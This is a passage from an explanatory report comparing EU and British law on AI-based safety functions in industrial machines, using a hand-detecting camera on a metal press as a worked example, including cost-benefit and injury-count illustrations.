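- keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events automatically;
- give users clear instructions and make human oversight possible;
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system, monitor the AI after sale and report serious incidents.

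Many of these duties match the stages of a safety case, but the Act does not set a maximum rate of missed dangers. If a provider kept excellent records about a camera that misses one hand in 20, an assessor would still have to judge whether the camera was good enough for the press.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet in December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products, but lawmakers postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

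| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in products such as lifts |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The duties will not apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, which the AI Act leaves to their own laws. Regulators have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules, as EASA is doing for aviation. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group.

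### Learned safety functions in machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Its definition of a safety component is narrower than the AI Act's because a component must meet all four conditions: it is intended for a safety function, it is sold separately, its failure would endanger people, and the machine can work without it. The software that starts the press's next stroke would not qualify because the press needs it to work, but the whole press must still be safe.

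The regulation has three levels of assessment:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Learned safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" | Always a notified body |
| Hand-loaded metal presses, devices that detect people, and other listed products | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Machines not on either list | The manufacturer |

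A notified body can examine a sample of the product, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit. If a manufacturer builds a self-evolving safety function into its own machine, only that function needs the strictest treatment.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and most learned components stop changing once training ends. Intertek France (2025), part of a testing and certification group, argues that a model can count as self-evolving even if all its learning took place before sale. The regulation requires outside assessment partly because of uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technologies. Intertek's reading fits this reason, since the uncertainty is just as great for a camera model that has stopped learning.

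But another passage supports a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards they can foresee at the time of sale from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. A frozen model does not evolve after sale. The Commission's expert group on machinery approved some chapters of a guide to the regulation on 5 November 2026, but IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, notes that these chapters may still change. The guide will not be legally binding.

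The Omnibus requires the Commission to add the AI Act's main high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that manufacturers can use the harmonised standards written for the AI Act until there are harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says the change is meant to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

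Trade unions object to the gap before 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that standards cannot create protections missing from the law, and that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act. The second claim is largely right about training data, but the regulation already requires outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions. It also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to record their safety decisions and keep the data for a year. Whether these rules help someone injured while working beside a machine with a frozen model again depends on the meaning of "self-evolving".

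### Britain's general duty

The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 sets goals and lets employers choose how to meet them, so it applies to AI without mentioning it. According to HSE, employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable".

British courts have interpreted "reasonably practicable" since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. An employer has to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and can leave out a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If HSE prosecutes, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

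Suppose a press with a conventional guard has a one in 200 chance of causing a serious hand injury each year, and a camera would halve that chance. If the employer values preventing such an injury at £400,000, the camera is worth £1,000 a year. A cost of £1,500 a year exceeds the benefit but is probably not grossly disproportionate to it, so the employer should fit the camera. At £50,000 a year, the employer could reasonably refuse. The courts have not set an exact ratio of cost to benefit above which an employer may refuse.

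The general duty can therefore require employers to add AI once it is cheap and dependable enough. Employers would then have to justify leaving AI out, as Kindermann predicted.

British law also has more specific rules, such as the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, which require employers to keep people away from dangerous moving parts or stop the parts before anyone reaches them. HSE also enforces rules on the supply of workplace machinery. Employers in the EU have general duties to protect workers too. The main difference is that the EU is writing specific requirements that AI must meet before it is sold, whereas Britain relies more on the employer's judgement.

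That judgement is difficult for employers who do not know what type of AI their cameras use, as was the case for some in HSE's survey. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI as part of its 2026/27 work, and wants employers eventually to manage AI risks as they would any other risk.

### One camera on a press

Suppose a company sells a camera for metal presses that workers load by hand. The camera stops the press when its model detects a hand in the danger zone, and the model does not change after training.

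From January 2027, a company selling the camera in the EU has to establish whether the model counts as self-evolving. If it does, a notified body must assess the camera. If it does not, the company can assess the camera itself, but only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, because the camera detects people. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards for AI were available under the Machinery Regulation, so the company will probably need a notified body either way until suitable standards appear.

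Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, according to draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). If the camera has to meet new AI requirements, a company that already has a certificate may not have to start again, because it can get a supplementary certificate for those requirements alone.

The meaning of "self-evolving" matters more if a manufacturer builds the camera into a machine that is on neither list, such as an ordinary conveyor. A notified body has to assess the camera under the broad reading, but the manufacturer assesses everything itself under the narrow one. The camera might then be exempt from the AI requirements due in 2028, because these apply only to high-risk AI, and a product's AI is high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment.

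In Britain, the press owner would first consider whether the camera replaces a light curtain or is added to one. If it replaces the curtain, the owner has to show that it stops the press at least as dependably, which would take a great many tests if hands enter the danger zone every few seconds. If it is added to the curtain, the owner mainly has to show that the camera cannot interfere with the curtain and that workers do not become careless.

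EU law gives this distinction less weight. In both cases the camera is meant to protect hands, so it has a safety function under the AI Act's definition. The Machinery Regulation's list of safety components includes devices that detect people, with no exception for extra ones, although the seller might argue that the failure of an extra camera endangers nobody while the light curtain works. Engineers using the ISO/IEC levels, by contrast, would distinguish the two uses by whether the factory takes safety credit for the camera.

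### Do strict rules discourage protection?

A company could try to avoid the EU's duties by selling the same camera as a parts counter that automatically pauses the press when something blocks its view. The pause would still prevent some hand injuries. If the press also had a light curtain, the company could argue that the camera was only a convenience because its failure would not endanger anyone. The strictest rules would then apply to the company that openly designed and tested its camera for safety.

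The exception for dangerous failures limits this problem. The duties still apply to AI added for convenience if its failure could hurt someone, so learned software that moves the press is subject to the same duties as a camera that stops it. The criticism is strongest for AI that adds extra protection, because if it fails, people have the protection they already had.

Rules for older products can also discourage makers from improving them. Under the AI Act, a lift maker that sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The maker might then discover that the door camera often misses wheelchairs. If retraining counts as a significant change, fixing the fault would make the lift subject to the full duties, which gives the maker a reason not to fix it.

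The reply is that people may come to depend on protection that was meant to be extra. Ståhl and Romani give an invented example of a forklift driver trained to use AI emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise the colleague, and the driver brakes just in time. A driver who had come to rely on the system might have braked too late. A factory might also remove its light curtain after a year without accidents, even if the camera's seller advised against it.

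An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 1,000 presses injure 10 people a year. A good camera design would reduce this to 7, but a bad one would raise it to 20 because workers would rely on the camera and reach in more often. One design in ten is bad, and an outside assessment takes a year but finds every bad design.

| Injuries | First year | Each later year | Total after three years |
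|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras sold at once | 8.3 | 8.3 | 24.9 |
| Cameras sold after assessment | 10 | 7 | 24 |

The delay leads to 1.7 more injuries in the first year, but by the end of the third, total injuries are lower with assessment than without it. This result assumes that every factory still buys a camera. If the cost of assessment led more than about 43 percent of factories not to buy one, or if the assessors failed to find the bad designs, assessment would never reduce the total.

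Some evidence suggests that the rules are burdensome. EU lawmakers concede in the Omnibus that compliance has cost more than expected, partly because standards were late. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the problem. But a costly rule does not necessarily keep safety products off the market. Invanta obtained a certificate for its person-detecting camera sensor before the new rules applied, which suggests that outside assessment can also help sell a product.

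HSE's survey gives weak evidence about other obstacles. Harrison reports in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive’s regulated sectors?* that respondents named problems such as integration with existing systems, poor data, distrust among workers and installation costs. Harrison's examples do not include regulation, but the respondents worked under Britain's flexible law, so their answers reveal little about the effect of stricter rules. HSE has also set up a trial scheme to explore what prevents construction companies from adopting safety technology.

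The evidence for the reply is also indirect. Studies of drivers and simulated air traffic control found that people paid less attention or reacted more slowly with more automation, but the studies did not count injuries. They also do not show that a notified body would have detected the problem, since a thorough examination of a camera may not reveal how workers will behave after six months beside it.

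Researchers could compare how many factories in Britain and the EU add person-detecting cameras after January 2027, and how injuries on their presses change. The difference might be small even if strict rules discourage such products, because a company that sells in both markets is likely to design one camera to meet the EU's rules. Records of cameras that were designed but never sold because the company decided against it would be more informative, but companies have little reason to publish them.
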